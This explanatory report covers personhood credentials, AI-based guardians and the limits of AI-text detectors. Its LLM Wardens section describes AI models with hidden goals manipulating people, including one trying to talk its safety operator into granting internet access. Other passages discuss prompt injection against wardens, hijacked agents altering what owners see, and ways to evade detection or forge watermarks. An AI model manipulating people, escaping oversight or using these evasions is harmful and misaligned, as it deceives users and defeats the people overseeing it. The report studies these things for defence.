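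World had verified more than 18 million people by July 2026, by its own count, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). Two years earlier it had announced 6 million sign-ups. Reddit is among the sites that accept World ID, though it checks only a few accounts. In October 2026 World launched a package for banks. FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) describes it as a combination of World's app, a tool for Zoom calls and AgentKit, which covers dealings involving AI agents. The Zoom tool became generally available at the same time.

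Bain Capital and VanEck are among the firms adopting the technology, and financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees, according to Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*. A blue badge on a Zoom call indicates that a participant is human and is who they claim to be. A bank has good reason to want both assurances when someone on a video call asks for a large transfer. But this differs from an anonymous credential, which is supposed to hide who the holder is.

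By 2024 regulators had investigated Worldcoin in several jurisdictions, and some governments had restricted its data collection on the grounds that it broke local law. *Personhood credentials* notes that some of these restrictions didn't last.

Buterin thought World's iris codes leaked little private information, although anyone who scanned a person's eye could check whether that person had enrolled. He worried more about the hardware. Outsiders can't confirm that an Orb has no backdoor, and whoever controlled a backdoor could create any number of fake people. World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that "everything is open source and auditable", but a published design doesn't prove that a particular Orb follows it.

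Governments already keep registers of people, and European Union law now obliges every member state to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. Each wallet holds a set of identity data that must be unique within the member state. Porcelli cites a European Commission paper, according to which possession of this data would be enough to indicate a human, provided that something limits its re-use. This route needs no new scanner or private company, but it has practical problems. Sites can recognise the same credential if its holder shows it directly to each of them, and any organisation that wants to query a wallet has to register, which is a burden for a small site such as a hobby forum. Buterin objects to government identity more broadly. He thinks it sacrifices too much privacy, and that governments can trivially attack a system they run themselves.

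Social vouching verifies people without relying on companies or states. To join Proof of Humanity, an applicant uploads a video, pays a deposit and finds an existing member to vouch for them. Others can then challenge the video before a decentralised court. BrightID holds group video calls in which people verify each other. These systems are cheap to join for anyone with a phone, but hard to join without the right friends. They can also expose members' faces or social connections. They are better at showing that an applicant is a real person than that the applicant has not already joined, since someone with two separate circles of friends may be able to get two credentials. Proof of Humanity had only about 17,000 members in 2022.

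*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) explores the "pseudonym party", a version with less paperwork where people turn up in person. It argues that people's right to take part in a digital democracy shouldn't depend on having an identity, because they can lose it, have it stolen or be coerced into misusing it.

### Idena and the puppeteers

Idena, a blockchain that launched in August 2019, relied on live tests and promised each person one vote and one reward. Every one to three weeks, all its users logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle consisted of photographs that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. Since everyone took the test at once, a person could rarely pass it on two accounts and very rarely on three. The bots of the time couldn't pass, although today's AI would probably find the puzzles much easier.

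Idena's designers had also anticipated that people would sell their accounts. They locked 20% of each account's earnings inside it, and withdrawing this money destroyed the account's status as a verified human. A seller could therefore take the buyer's payment and then withdraw the locked money, so a sensible buyer wouldn't trust a seller.

People rented out their accounts instead. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, found that organisers they call puppeteers controlled most of the hidden pools of accounts on the network. A puppeteer held the participants' secret keys and, at best, paid them to come back for each test. The rewards were small, between $2 and $14 for about half an hour's work every few weeks. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of all accounts and almost half the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19%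 of accounts.

This evidence is unusually good, because Nikulin founded Idena, Berman also holds its tokens, and neither had much to gain from publicising its failure. Idena paid people for being verified, so its record may exaggerate how common renting forum credentials would be. The test itself worked, in that real, distinct people sat it, but somebody else ran their accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that filtering out bots is easier than filtering out humans who act like bots on someone's instructions.

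### The Clear Human Web

Porcelli's proposal uses the EU wallet but avoids having every site query it. He wants a part of the public web with five properties:

- A person vouches for every visit, and a person stands behind every site.
- Nobody learns from the system who reads what, or who publishes which site.
- Nobody can link one person's visits to different sites, or separate sessions on the same site.
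- Within a set period, or epoch, a person can appear on any one site as at most *k* different visitors.
- A person may let a program use some of their own quota.

Once per epoch, a person's browser requests tokens from an issuer. The person's wallet proves to the issuer that it holds state identity data, without revealing a name or date of birth, and supplies a pseudonym made for that issuer. The issuer blindly signs *k* tokens and records only the pseudonym and the number of refills. A dishonest issuer could try to mark people by signing each person's tokens with a different key, so browsers accept only the key on a public list.

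When the person visits a participating site, the browser hands over one token. The site checks the token's signature without contacting the issuer, and opens a session if the signature is valid and it hasn't seen the token before. Only the issuer deals with wallets so, on Porcelli's reading of the rules, only the issuer has to register. The issuer changes its key at the end of each epoch, so all the old tokens stop working.

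If a site accepts several issuers, each with its own limit *k*ᵢ, a person can be at most the sum of those limits:

*N* ≤ *k*₁ + *k*₂ + …

This bound holds only if every issuer is honest and each person uses a single pseudonym with each issuer. Today's wallets let people delete a pseudonym and get a new one, so anyone willing to present their identity data again can collect another *k* tokens.

The version that sites could deploy first has another problem. Each token is valid for one session, and the issuer can't see where a person uses it, so *k* has to be large enough for all of that person's browsing. Someone who opens 20 sessions a day needs 600 tokens for a 30-day epoch, and could use all 600 on one site to appear there as 600 visitors.

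Reaching *k* = 1 requires wallets that can prove they hold the identity data without revealing it and can derive a separate pseudonym for each site. Designs have been proposed, and one published proof runs in under a second on a phone, but it still reveals at least one attribute of the holder. Until wallets support per-site pseudonyms, a site can end a misbehaving visitor's session but can't recognise that person if they return, so it can't keep them out for the rest of the epoch.

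### The bound in numbers

Suppose sites reach *k* = 1, a million people enrol, and 1% of them lend their credentials to an operator. The operator then gets at most 10,000 false identities on a site, however many agents it runs. This limit is the main attraction of the approach, because it depends on how many people are willing to lend their credentials, not on how good or cheap AI becomes.

Ten thousand accounts can still be a large share of a site. On a site with 50,000 genuine users, the operator would hold 10,000 of 60,000 accounts, or one in six. The share depends heavily on the size of the site and on *k*, as this table shows for genuine users who hold one account each.

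| Genuine users | False share if *k* = 1 | False share if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 67% | 95% |
| 50,000 | 17% | 67% |
| 500,000 | 2% | 17% |

Small communities are the most vulnerable. The limit applies to each site separately, so the operator can use the same 10,000 credentials on all of them. On the site with 50,000 genuine users, the operator could overturn any genuine majority smaller than 60–40, even if every genuine user voted. If only one in ten did, the operator's votes would outnumber theirs two to one.

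*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests measuring these systems by what an attacker has to pay for each key after the first. Ideally, the first key would be free and a second impossible to buy. Porcelli mentions a marketplace where AI agents hire people for jobs that include credential fraud, at a median of $25. At that price, 10,000 credentials would cost $250,000. This would ruin most spammers, who make very little from each account, but a government or an industry facing an expensive regulation could easily afford it.

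### Objections and replies

Renting is the most serious objection, and Idena shows that the standard reply, regular re-authentication, is weak. Re-authentication helps against theft and one-off sales because the thief or buyer eventually needs the original person, but a renter can just pay that person to come back. Cryptographers have proposed tokens that expose their owner after too many uses, and others that let a buyer steal the seller's secret, which would make lending riskier. Neither is part of the standard that Porcelli builds on. Scarcity may help more, because someone who has only one credential and needs it for their own accounts gives up more by lending it than an Idena user did.

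Theft has no perfect remedy either. A stolen credential is hardly worth stealing if its owner can quickly cancel and replace it, but if replacement is too easy, people can collect several credentials.

Requiring proof of personhood would also shut some people out. Around 850 million people have no official identification. The EU wallet route excludes anyone without the necessary identity data, including residents of other countries, and anyone without a suitable device. Iris scanning excludes the few people without an iris and those who don't live near an Orb. *Personhood credentials* suggests accepting several issuers with different methods, and keeping credentials optional for basic services. This is the right response, but it weakens the bound on how many accounts an operator can hold. If a site accepts three issuers, and the 10,000 lenders enrol with all of them, the operator has 30,000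 accounts. On the site with 50,000 genuine users, the operator's share of accounts rises from one in six to three in eight.

An issuer can refuse people it dislikes or approve people who don't exist. Approving fake people would do more damage to the calculation above, because a single dishonest issuer can create more false identities than any number of renters. Buterin reports that World's team proposed regular audits of Orbs. He also wants World IDs to carry provable information about which manufacturer's Orb produced them, so that sites can stop accepting a bad batch. Porcelli's sites could drop a dishonest issuer from the public list, but he leaves open who should run it.

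A government could also force its citizens to enrol with a key that the government holds. Buterin points out that it might even do this covertly by hiding iris scanners in passport control booths. Having several competing issuers would do little to protect people from their own state, although sites elsewhere could reject the credentials once they learned of the scheme.

The cryptography stops sites from using a credential to track people, but they can still use network addresses and the many other methods they already have. Under Porcelli's first version, a state that runs an issuer, or obtains its records, can see who collects tokens and how often, though not where they spend them. The state can also revoke someone's identity data, which cuts off their supply of tokens at the next refill. South warns that in some countries even going to an enrolment office could be risky.

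In a 2025 post covered by Biometric Update, Buterin added an objection that better cryptography can't remove. He argues that the rule of one identity per person is itself a source of risk, and he prefers "pluralistic" systems. Someone who posts about work under one name and about an illness under another, on the same site, needs two accounts, which the rule forbids. The site could allow everyone three accounts, but the operator would then also get three for every rented credential.

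Defenders of credentials reply that the realistic alternative may be worse for privacy. *Personhood credentials* warns that institutions swamped by fake users could resort to checks that tie people's legal identities to everything they do online. Something like this has already begun with age checks. Porcelli cites research finding that, in American states that require them, one provider serves over 60% of the sites that verify visitors and often demands face photographs and government documents. A token that reveals nothing about its holder is clearly better than that, though it would still be a new requirement on forums that now ask for nothing.

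Finally, a verified person can post whatever a machine writes for them, or hand the whole account to an agent. *Personhood credentials* acknowledges this but argues that the harm is smaller in scale. A swindler who gives an AI one verified dating profile can deceive fewer people than one with a thousand profiles, and a liar with one account can't fake a crowd of supporters. But limiting accounts doesn't protect Wikipedia's volunteers from machine-written articles, since a thousand real editors could each paste one in and pass every check.

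Credentials work in some cases where a text detector fails. Suppose an operator's AI searches for real people's posts that suit a political campaign and reposts them from 50,000 accounts. People wrote every word, so even a perfect detector of machine text would not flag the posts. A limit of one account per person would reduce the 50,000 accounts to the number of credentials the operator could rent.

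## The case for defending with AI

Credentials protect only places that can require them. An email inbox has to accept messages from strangers, an online shop has to admit new customers, and a program connected to the internet may receive data from anyone. Supporters of counter-AI base their case on these places, where people can't keep agents out. Rules won't help much there, since someone who sends an agent to steal passwords is already breaking the law.

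AI can also respond to bots faster than human moderators can. In Stack Overflow's *How AI is helping us build better communities* (2025), Alex Pentland, a professor at MIT and Stanford, warns that someone can now start 30,000 bots in a fraction of a second to fake a majority or manipulate a financial market. A moderator who spent ten seconds on each bot would need about 83 hours to check them all. Software can keep up, and AI can also judge what a message means. A limit on accounts would hold back the same bots without anyone reading their posts, so the argument from speed is strongest where nobody can impose such a limit.

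Finally, counter-AI lets people keep the benefits of AI. A scam filter need not remove a machine-translated question about software licences, the kind of post that r/opensource now rejects.

### Defensive acceleration

The best-known form of this outlook is d/acc, which Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" means acceleration, and the "d" stands for several words, mainly defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin wants developers to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving more power to a central authority.

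Buterin thinks these two aims support each other. Switzerland could leave much of its power to its cantons partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people tend to accept a strong protector, who may then become the main danger. He expects that better online tools for blocking people and detecting scams would reduce the need to fight over censorship.

Buterin divides digital defence by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber-defence covers cases where they will agree, such as someone breaking into a digital wallet, and info-defence covers cases where they often won't, such as a misleading political post. He also counts the zero-knowledge proofs behind personhood credentials as defensive technology, so his programme includes some tools of segregation.

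In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025), the best-known advocate of defensive technology, responds to the criticism he found most compelling, from people who work on AI safety. They said that his plan might work if strong AI were 50 years away, but that it could be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. Buterin largely accepts that time may be short. He would make users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for damage. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. He calls both measures temporary stopgaps to allow time to build defences, which he doesn't assume will be ready otherwise.

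In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applies the idea to persuasion. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and, in one ending, kills almost everyone. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He wants each person to have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. A super-persuasive AI would then have to convince a person helped by an AI only slightly less intelligent than itself.

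Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write that version of the story. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong, he predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining how the analysers got built. This seems to be the main difficulty, because an analyser only slightly weaker than the strongest AI has to come from a company that already has nearly the strongest AI, and in the scenario those companies' own systems have gone wrong. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead, so he wants AI capabilities to spread more widely. The difficulty is much smaller for today's scams and sales pitches, because several competing companies offer good models.

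### Personal defenders

Pentland reached a similar proposal from a more ordinary starting point, a panel with the chief technology officers of five very large corporations. All five had built "AI buddies" for their staff. A buddy is a simple local AI that has read the manual and the newsletter its user ignored, and can remind them what is going on. Pentland now wants to work with Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products for its subscribers, to build buddies for everybody.

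He calls the public version a loyal agent. "It uses your data, but it doesn't share it," he said in a talk covered by Legal Tech Monitor's *The Power of Choice* (2025). It could run on a phone or laptop and help its owner with government benefits, medical decisions or shopping. Consumer Reports' *Meet Your Loyal AI Defender* presents the idea as a comic about a superhero that protects a shopper from the first purchase to the returns desk.

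*Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025), a law journal article, proposes personal agents that question and contest the decisions of institutions' AI. If a bank's software refused someone a loan, their agent could ask for the reasons and dispute them. Most people now face such systems alone and usually don't know which questions to ask.

### Four ways to use AI for defence

A filter checks content before a person acts on it. It compares a message's links, payment addresses and sender details with lists of known scams. A language model can also read the text for signs that the lists would miss, such as a supposed relative who urgently needs gift cards. The filter combines the results into a score and blocks or labels the message if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more scams but also more genuine messages. Buterin's example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages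 on the phone itself and checks web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. Reddit uses related AI filters across its whole site.

A guardian advises the person who receives a message and leaves the message itself alone. A warden model is a guardian that warns a person of manipulation in a conversation with an AI, though the person still decides what to do. After each message from the AI, the warden reads the transcript so far and either sends the person a private note or stays silent.

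AI can generate traps that waste an unwanted crawler's time and computing power. Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth in March 2025 for crawlers that ignore a site's instructions to stay away. The company uses an AI model to generate many pages in advance, filled with real scientific facts unrelated to the site. When it suspects that a visitor is an unauthorised crawler, it adds links, hidden from people, to these pages. The crawler follows one and finds more links to useless text. Hardly any human would follow four links into this maze, so Cloudflare also learns that the visitor is a bot and can use its characteristics to recognise others.

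Unlike a plain block, the trap doesn't alert the operator that the crawler needs a new disguise. But the operator can counter the trap by limiting how many links the crawler follows or by checking which links are visible to people. The trap also doesn't stop an agent that visits a single page to post a comment.

Repair systems look for flaws that an intruder could use. An AI reads a program's code and picks out a likely flaw, such as a place where an overlong input would overwrite part of the computer's memory. It then constructs an input that triggers the flaw, which shows that the flaw is real. Next it writes a patch, reruns that input, and runs the program's other tests to check that the patch hasn't broken anything. Ideally, a human maintainer reviews the change before release.

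Buterin expects developers eventually to do all this automatically before they publish any code, leaving attackers with few flaws to find. He admits that attackers would gain if they alone had a very good bug finder. He also expects some flaws to survive because people's intentions are complicated, and others because companies will prefer new features to better security in code that doesn't seem critical. AI systems already find and fix real flaws, though attackers can also use them to find flaws.

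### The *LLM Wardens* study

Some direct evidence supports guardians. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) recruited 120 people online and had each make four decisions while chatting with an AI. Participants hired one of two candidates, decided which files a coding assistant could open, chose a business plan to pitch to a board, and invested in one of three simulated funds. In two of the conversations, assigned at random, the AI had a hidden goal that went against the participant's interests, and in the other two it helped honestly.

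Some participants also had a warden. The adversary was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model. The warden could read the conversation but not the adversary's private reasoning, and it couldn't block anything.

Participants made the choice the adversary wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The size of this drop varied between decisions, as did the warden's effect when the other AI was honest.

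| Decision | What the adversary wanted | Fall in its success, in percentage points | Effect of the warden in honest conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 (not statistically significant) | Often treated a discussion of trade-offs as steering |
| File access | The user's whole home directory | 39 | Led people to offer less, such as single files |
| Board pitch | A bold plan with a probably worse payoff | 38 | Moved people towards the better plan |
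| Investment | A poorer fund with a high broker's fee | 45 | Made some people worry too much about the worst case |

The warden may have done best in the investment scenario because people could calculate the right answer. In one case it told a participant who had already worked out the best fund to stick to their calculations. Comparing two job candidates takes more judgement, and an honest adviser who raises a doubt about the favourite looks a lot like a manipulative one. Each scenario had few participants, though, so the differences between scenarios could partly be due to chance.

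The study counted the adversary as successful whenever the final decision matched its goal, and nobody made the decisions without an AI to talk to, so some of the remaining 30% may have preferred the bolder plan or the weaker candidate anyway. The figure also describes a single conversation. If an attacker could try the same person three times, and each attempt had an independent 30.4% chance, at least one would succeed about 66% of the time, roughly the success rate of one attempt against somebody with no warden. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since a person who has seen through one pitch may be warier of the next, but a determined attacker can still undo some of the warden's protection by trying repeatedly.

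The adversary was an off-the-shelf model that nobody had trained against the warden, and its prompt didn't mention that a third party might be reading. A real attacker could rehearse against a popular warden thousands of times and keep the tactics that worked. The result is therefore good evidence that a warden helps against an unprepared manipulator, but weak evidence about a prepared one. The warden was also an ordinary model with a prompt, so defenders could improve too. Wachowiak and colleagues plan to build dedicated wardens.

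They also ran 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 scenarios, with another language model taking the human's place. The scenarios included a vote, a sales call to a charity, and an AI that tries to talk its safety operator into giving it internet access. In the 9,408 runs that tested the warden's basic effect, the warden cut the adversary's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. In most of the scenarios that were also run with people, the simulated targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so the simulation is more useful for comparing wardens than for predicting how people will behave.

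One such comparison matters a lot for Buterin's argument. In each of the simulation's seven model families, the strongest model played the adversary and the weakest played the target. A warden no more capable than the target cut the adversary's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%. A middling warden cut it to 12.8%, and one as capable as the adversary cut it to 10.8%, so most of the benefit came from having any warden at all.

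Wardens helped the target a lot despite being no cleverer than it, which seems odd. They probably helped partly by making the target suspicious, because a prompt that told it to watch for manipulation also worked fairly well. But several wardens did better than that prompt. Explanations mattered too, as the adversary's success was 23 points lower when the warden could say what was wrong than when it could only send a fixed warning. It may also be easier to recognise a guilt trip in somebody else's conversation than to invent a good one. It is unknown whether wardens would help as much against an AI far more persuasive than any of the models in the study.

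In honest conversations, however, the warden reduced the share of people who made the appropriate decision by 8.6 percentage points on average, compared with 14.8 points in simulation. If a wrong decision is equally bad in honest and manipulative conversations, then at the rates for human participants, the warden improves decisions overall only when more than about one conversation in five is manipulative. Few people encounter manipulation that often in their conversations with AI. If giving in to a manipulator is ten times as bad as being too cautious with an honest assistant, the threshold drops to about one in 42. This suggests turning a warden on for a stranger's investment offer and leaving it off for help with a recipe.

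### Recognising harm without recognising AI

The instructions for the warden list false urgency, impersonated authority, guilt, and pressure that grows after someone resists. Human con artists use all of these too, so a warden that detected them would be just as useful against a person. A repair system depends even less on who the attacker is, because a hole in a program is equally dangerous whether a person or an AI agent finds it first. A scam filter can check where a link leads without identifying who wrote the message.

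Other kinds of counter-AI do have to recognise AI, or at least automation. An AI-text detector is useless if it can't tell machine prose from human prose. AI Labyrinth also has to pick out automated visitors, but its mistakes do little harm because a person who sets it off by accident will probably never notice the hidden links.

As models learn to write and act more like people, any defence that depends on telling the two apart gets harder. A harm-based defence isn't weakened by that change alone, but it could still fail if manipulation became subtler, so that each message looked reasonable and only the overall effect was bad.

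However, recognising harm doesn't help people who object to AI as such. A warden would not warn them about a polite, competent agent that fixes a "good first issue", or about a flood of harmless but machine-written hotel reviews. People in these communities need to know who or what is taking part, and harm-based counter-AI can't provide that information.

A guardian must also decide what counts as harm, and here Buterin's distinction between cyber-defence and info-defence applies again. A request for somebody's entire home directory to build a simple website is clearly excessive, but a charity's emotional appeal may use guilt and urgency and still be entirely true. The more a guardian deals with cases like the charity appeal, the more its judgements reflect its designer's values. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a warden might be more suspicious of some groups or value systems than of others.

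### Can people trust a guardian?

A warden has to read an attacker's messages, so the attacker can include text meant to deceive the warden as well as the person it protects. The safest response is to give the warden few powers. If it can only add private notes, a warden tricked into staying silent leaves its user roughly where they would have been without it, though perhaps with a false sense of safety.

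Personal assistants often have much more power than that. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Krebs on Security (2026), found hundreds of badly configured servers exposed online that were running OpenClaw, the software behind TomWikiAssist and MJ Rathbun. An intruder could read months of private messages and, because the owner reads messages through the agent, "manipulate what the human sees" by hiding or altering them. A hijacked guardian with this access is much worse than none. For legal questions, Pentland proposes putting an ordinary program with fixed rules beside the language model, because nobody can persuade a fixed rule to make an exception. This works for enforcing a spending limit, but nobody has a fixed rule for detecting manipulation.

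Guardians that share a model may also fail together. The simulation gives some reassurance, because the best wardens were the same models as the adversaries they watched. Sharing a model evidently doesn't stop a warden from recognising its adversary's tactics when a prompt has told each of them which side it is on. But an attacker who finds a string of words that disables a model can use it on everyone whose guardian runs on that model. A scammer could presumably try the string that stopped TomWikiAssist on any guardian built on Claude. Using several models from different companies would help, but it would also cause more false alarms.

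A guardian may also serve the company that supplies it rather than its user. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*, the project with Consumer Reports, identifies a central risk that companies will optimise agents for vendors, platforms or hidden incentives. A guardian could warn its user about every pushy seller except the one that pays its maker, and the user would see only good advice. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* calls for agents that resist hidden kickbacks. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* proposes that the law treat both the companies that develop agents and those that deploy them as fiduciaries, who must act in their clients' best interests as a lawyer does.

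A legal duty would help most where somebody can detect a breach, but selective silence is hard to detect from one person's conversations. The Loyal Agents project therefore plans to publish ratings, using a language model to judge how loyal each agent is. The plan is sensible, although the judge could also be fooled. Pentland is frank about agents' present shortcomings in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, written with Cheong, Hua and colleagues. The paper raises problems of loyalty, trust and accountability that the professions have long had ways to handle.

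People with guardians may stop judging for themselves, but judging without help is also risky. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4, now a very old model, to choose a clothing brand for investment. When they questioned its recommendation, it produced more supporting statistics. When they pressed harder, it apologised and flattered them but kept its conclusion. The researchers advise companies to train staff to recognise these tactics, to check facts outside the chat, and to run separate "judge agents" that criticise the first AI's output.

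Still, a person who has a guardian may come to assume that anything it doesn't flag is safe. Participants in the warden study rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 after only a few conversations. The study was too short to show whether people become less careful after a year or learn to spot the tactics the warden points out. If a warden gives its reasons, people can at least check them.

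Running a warden is cheap, which weakens the last objection, that good defenders may go only to those who can pay. Wachowiak and colleagues spent $1,050 on model access, about a third of it on preliminary tests and side experiments, so each main simulated conversation cost roughly four cents for all the models involved. One of the two wardens with the best balance between protection and false alarms was Gemma 3 4B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop. Running it locally also helps with privacy, since the conversation need not leave the machine.

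Getting people to use a warden is harder. Those most at risk from scams are often the least likely to install protective software, so Buterin wants scam protection built into wallets and browsers by default. If half the population had wardens and an attacker approached everybody, the attacker would still steer nearly 48% of people at the study's rates. Buterin accepts that universal adoption is very difficult. For the extreme case in *AI 2027*, he argues that it may be enough to equip politicians, civil servants, programmers and others who directly make the critical decisions. That might prevent a takeover, but it wouldn't protect pensioners from phone scams.

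## Can a detector tell AI from people?

A guardian can look for manipulation without knowing who wrote a message, but the editors of an encyclopedia that bars AI-written articles need a detector, as does a pollster who wants to know what people think. A detector can mistake a person's work for AI or miss AI text. Its false positive rate is the share of human cases it flags as AI. Most detectors score each text against a threshold, as scam filters do, and a stricter threshold for flagging text as AI means fewer false positives but more missed AI text.

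Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero are neural networks trained on large collections of human and machine text. Many free detectors instead measure how predictable the words are, since language models tend to choose more predictable words than people do.

### The best evidence for detectors

The best detectors are very accurate on text written entirely by a person or entirely by a chatbot. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and RoBERTa, an open-source detector. According to Pangram's website, the test used 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 and 1,992 that AI wrote. The Becker Friedman Institute's brief on the study (2025) reports that Pangram's error rates were near zero, while the open-source detector mistook up to 78% of human text for AI.

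Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution set a limit on false positives, which they call a policy cap, and then compare how much AI text each detector misses under that cap. At a strict cap of 0.5%, only Pangram kept its accuracy.

Despite its title, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) confirms the low false positive rate in a later test. The study used 642 abstracts of academic papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013–15, long before ChatGPT, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote new abstracts from the papers, Pangram missed under 3% of them and GPTZero about 15%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also finds very low false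 positive rates for both detectors on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT's release.

Testers can be sure that a person wrote a text unaided only if the text is old, so these results may not hold for the many people who now write with some help from AI. All three commercial detectors also lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth's account of the Jabarian and Imas study, and many forum comments are shorter than that.

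### A limit on every detector

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived a limit that relates two quantities and applies to any detector, including future ones.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is a measure of a detector's accuracy. The curve plots the share of AI text the detector catches against its false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the chance that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

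The second is the distance between human and AI writing, measured by total variation distance (TV). For any set of texts, there is a probability that a person would write a text in the set and a probability that an AI would. TV is the largest gap between these two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if people and AI are equally likely to write any given text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

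The limit follows in three steps:

1. At any threshold, the texts that a detector flags form a set. AI text lands in that set as often as the detector catches AI, and human text lands in it at the false positive rate. The gap between these two rates can't exceed TV.
2. The share of AI text caught is therefore at most the false positive rate plus TV, and of course never more than 1.
3. The best possible curve starts at a height of TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, and then stays flat. The area under the sloping part is (1 − TV²)/2 and the area under the flat part is TV.

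Adding the two areas gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text a detector can catch at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |

A detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.875 would still miss at least 49% of AI text at a 1% false positive rate. To catch 90% at that rate, the total variation distance between AI and human text must be at least 0.89.

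The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as models improve. They admit that this is hard to test, because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts. Their evidence comes from small models trained on artificial data and from the GPT-2 family, for which they simplified the calculation by sorting all words and word fragments into five groups. In both cases, larger models came closer to the original text.

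More recent results give little support to this assumption, at least for chatbots. In one comparison, Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to polish the 2013–15 abstracts, and Pangram distinguished the polished versions from the originals with an AUROC of 0.98. By the same formula, this implies a TV of at least about 0.8 between the two sets, even though Gemini 3 Flash is far more capable than GPT-2.

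*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation. A base model has only learned to continue text. Companies then train it further to follow instructions and act as a helpful assistant. The Carnegie Mellon researchers gave both kinds of model the first sentence of a human-written passage and had them continue it. On GPTZero, the average probability of human authorship was 96.7% for text from the base version of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, and 30.3% for text from the assistant version. On Pangram, the figures were 98.8% and 17.1%.

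Current detectors therefore seem to recognise an assistant's style more than machine writing in general. A company can make a model more capable without making it harder to detect, and a small, unremarkable model can go undetected. Detector makers might partly fix this by also training on text from base models. Nobody has measured the total variation distance (TV) between base models' text and people's, so it is unclear how much detection could improve.

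AI companies could also increase TV with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. In one test that Sadasivan and colleagues cite, a watermark detector caught 99.8% of AI text at 1% false positives. But every major model would need a watermark, because people who wanted to avoid detection could use a model without one. In Sadasivan and colleagues' own experiments, automatic rewriting cut the detection of watermarked passages from 99.3% to 9.7%. They also found that a person could learn enough of the pattern to write text that passed for watermarked, and could use it to frame the model's developer.

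### Many posts from one account

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the limit but object that it covers only a single sample. Their example is a Twitter account, which may have hundreds of posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same kind of source, the TV between human and AI collections rises towards 1 as the number of posts grows, however small it is for a single post.

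Suppose a detector flags 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts. Its result for a single post is almost worthless. But out of 400 posts from one account, it should flag about 220 if an AI runs the account and about 180 if a person does. A moderator who acts only when more than half the posts are flagged will be wrong about 2% of the time. With 100 posts the error rate is about 16%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%.

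The number of posts a detector needs grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it. Detection is possible in principle unless the two distributions are identical, but if a detector needs 400 posts to identify an account, the account will have published them before it is caught. An operator can also spread its posts over many accounts so that none has enough posts to classify. Personhood credentials would help by limiting the number of accounts.

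This argument is weakest where it assumes that samples are independent, although Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a version for samples that depend on each other. A detector's mistakes about one person tend to have the same cause each time. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that detectors misclassified more than 60% of English exam essays by non-native speakers. If someone's ordinary prose resembles AI prose, checking another 400 of their posts will make a moderator more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

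Moderators also have to account for false positives accumulating across a person's posts. In the admissions study, false positive rates were higher per applicant than per essay because each applicant submitted several essays. With a false positive rate of 0.5% per post and independent errors, a person with 500 posts has a 92% chance of getting at least one flag. A rule that bans anyone after one flag would eventually remove most of a forum's regulars, so moderators should look at the share of a person's posts that are flagged.

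### Edited and rewritten text

So far the text has been entirely human or entirely machine-made. Detectors have much more trouble with text that both had a hand in.

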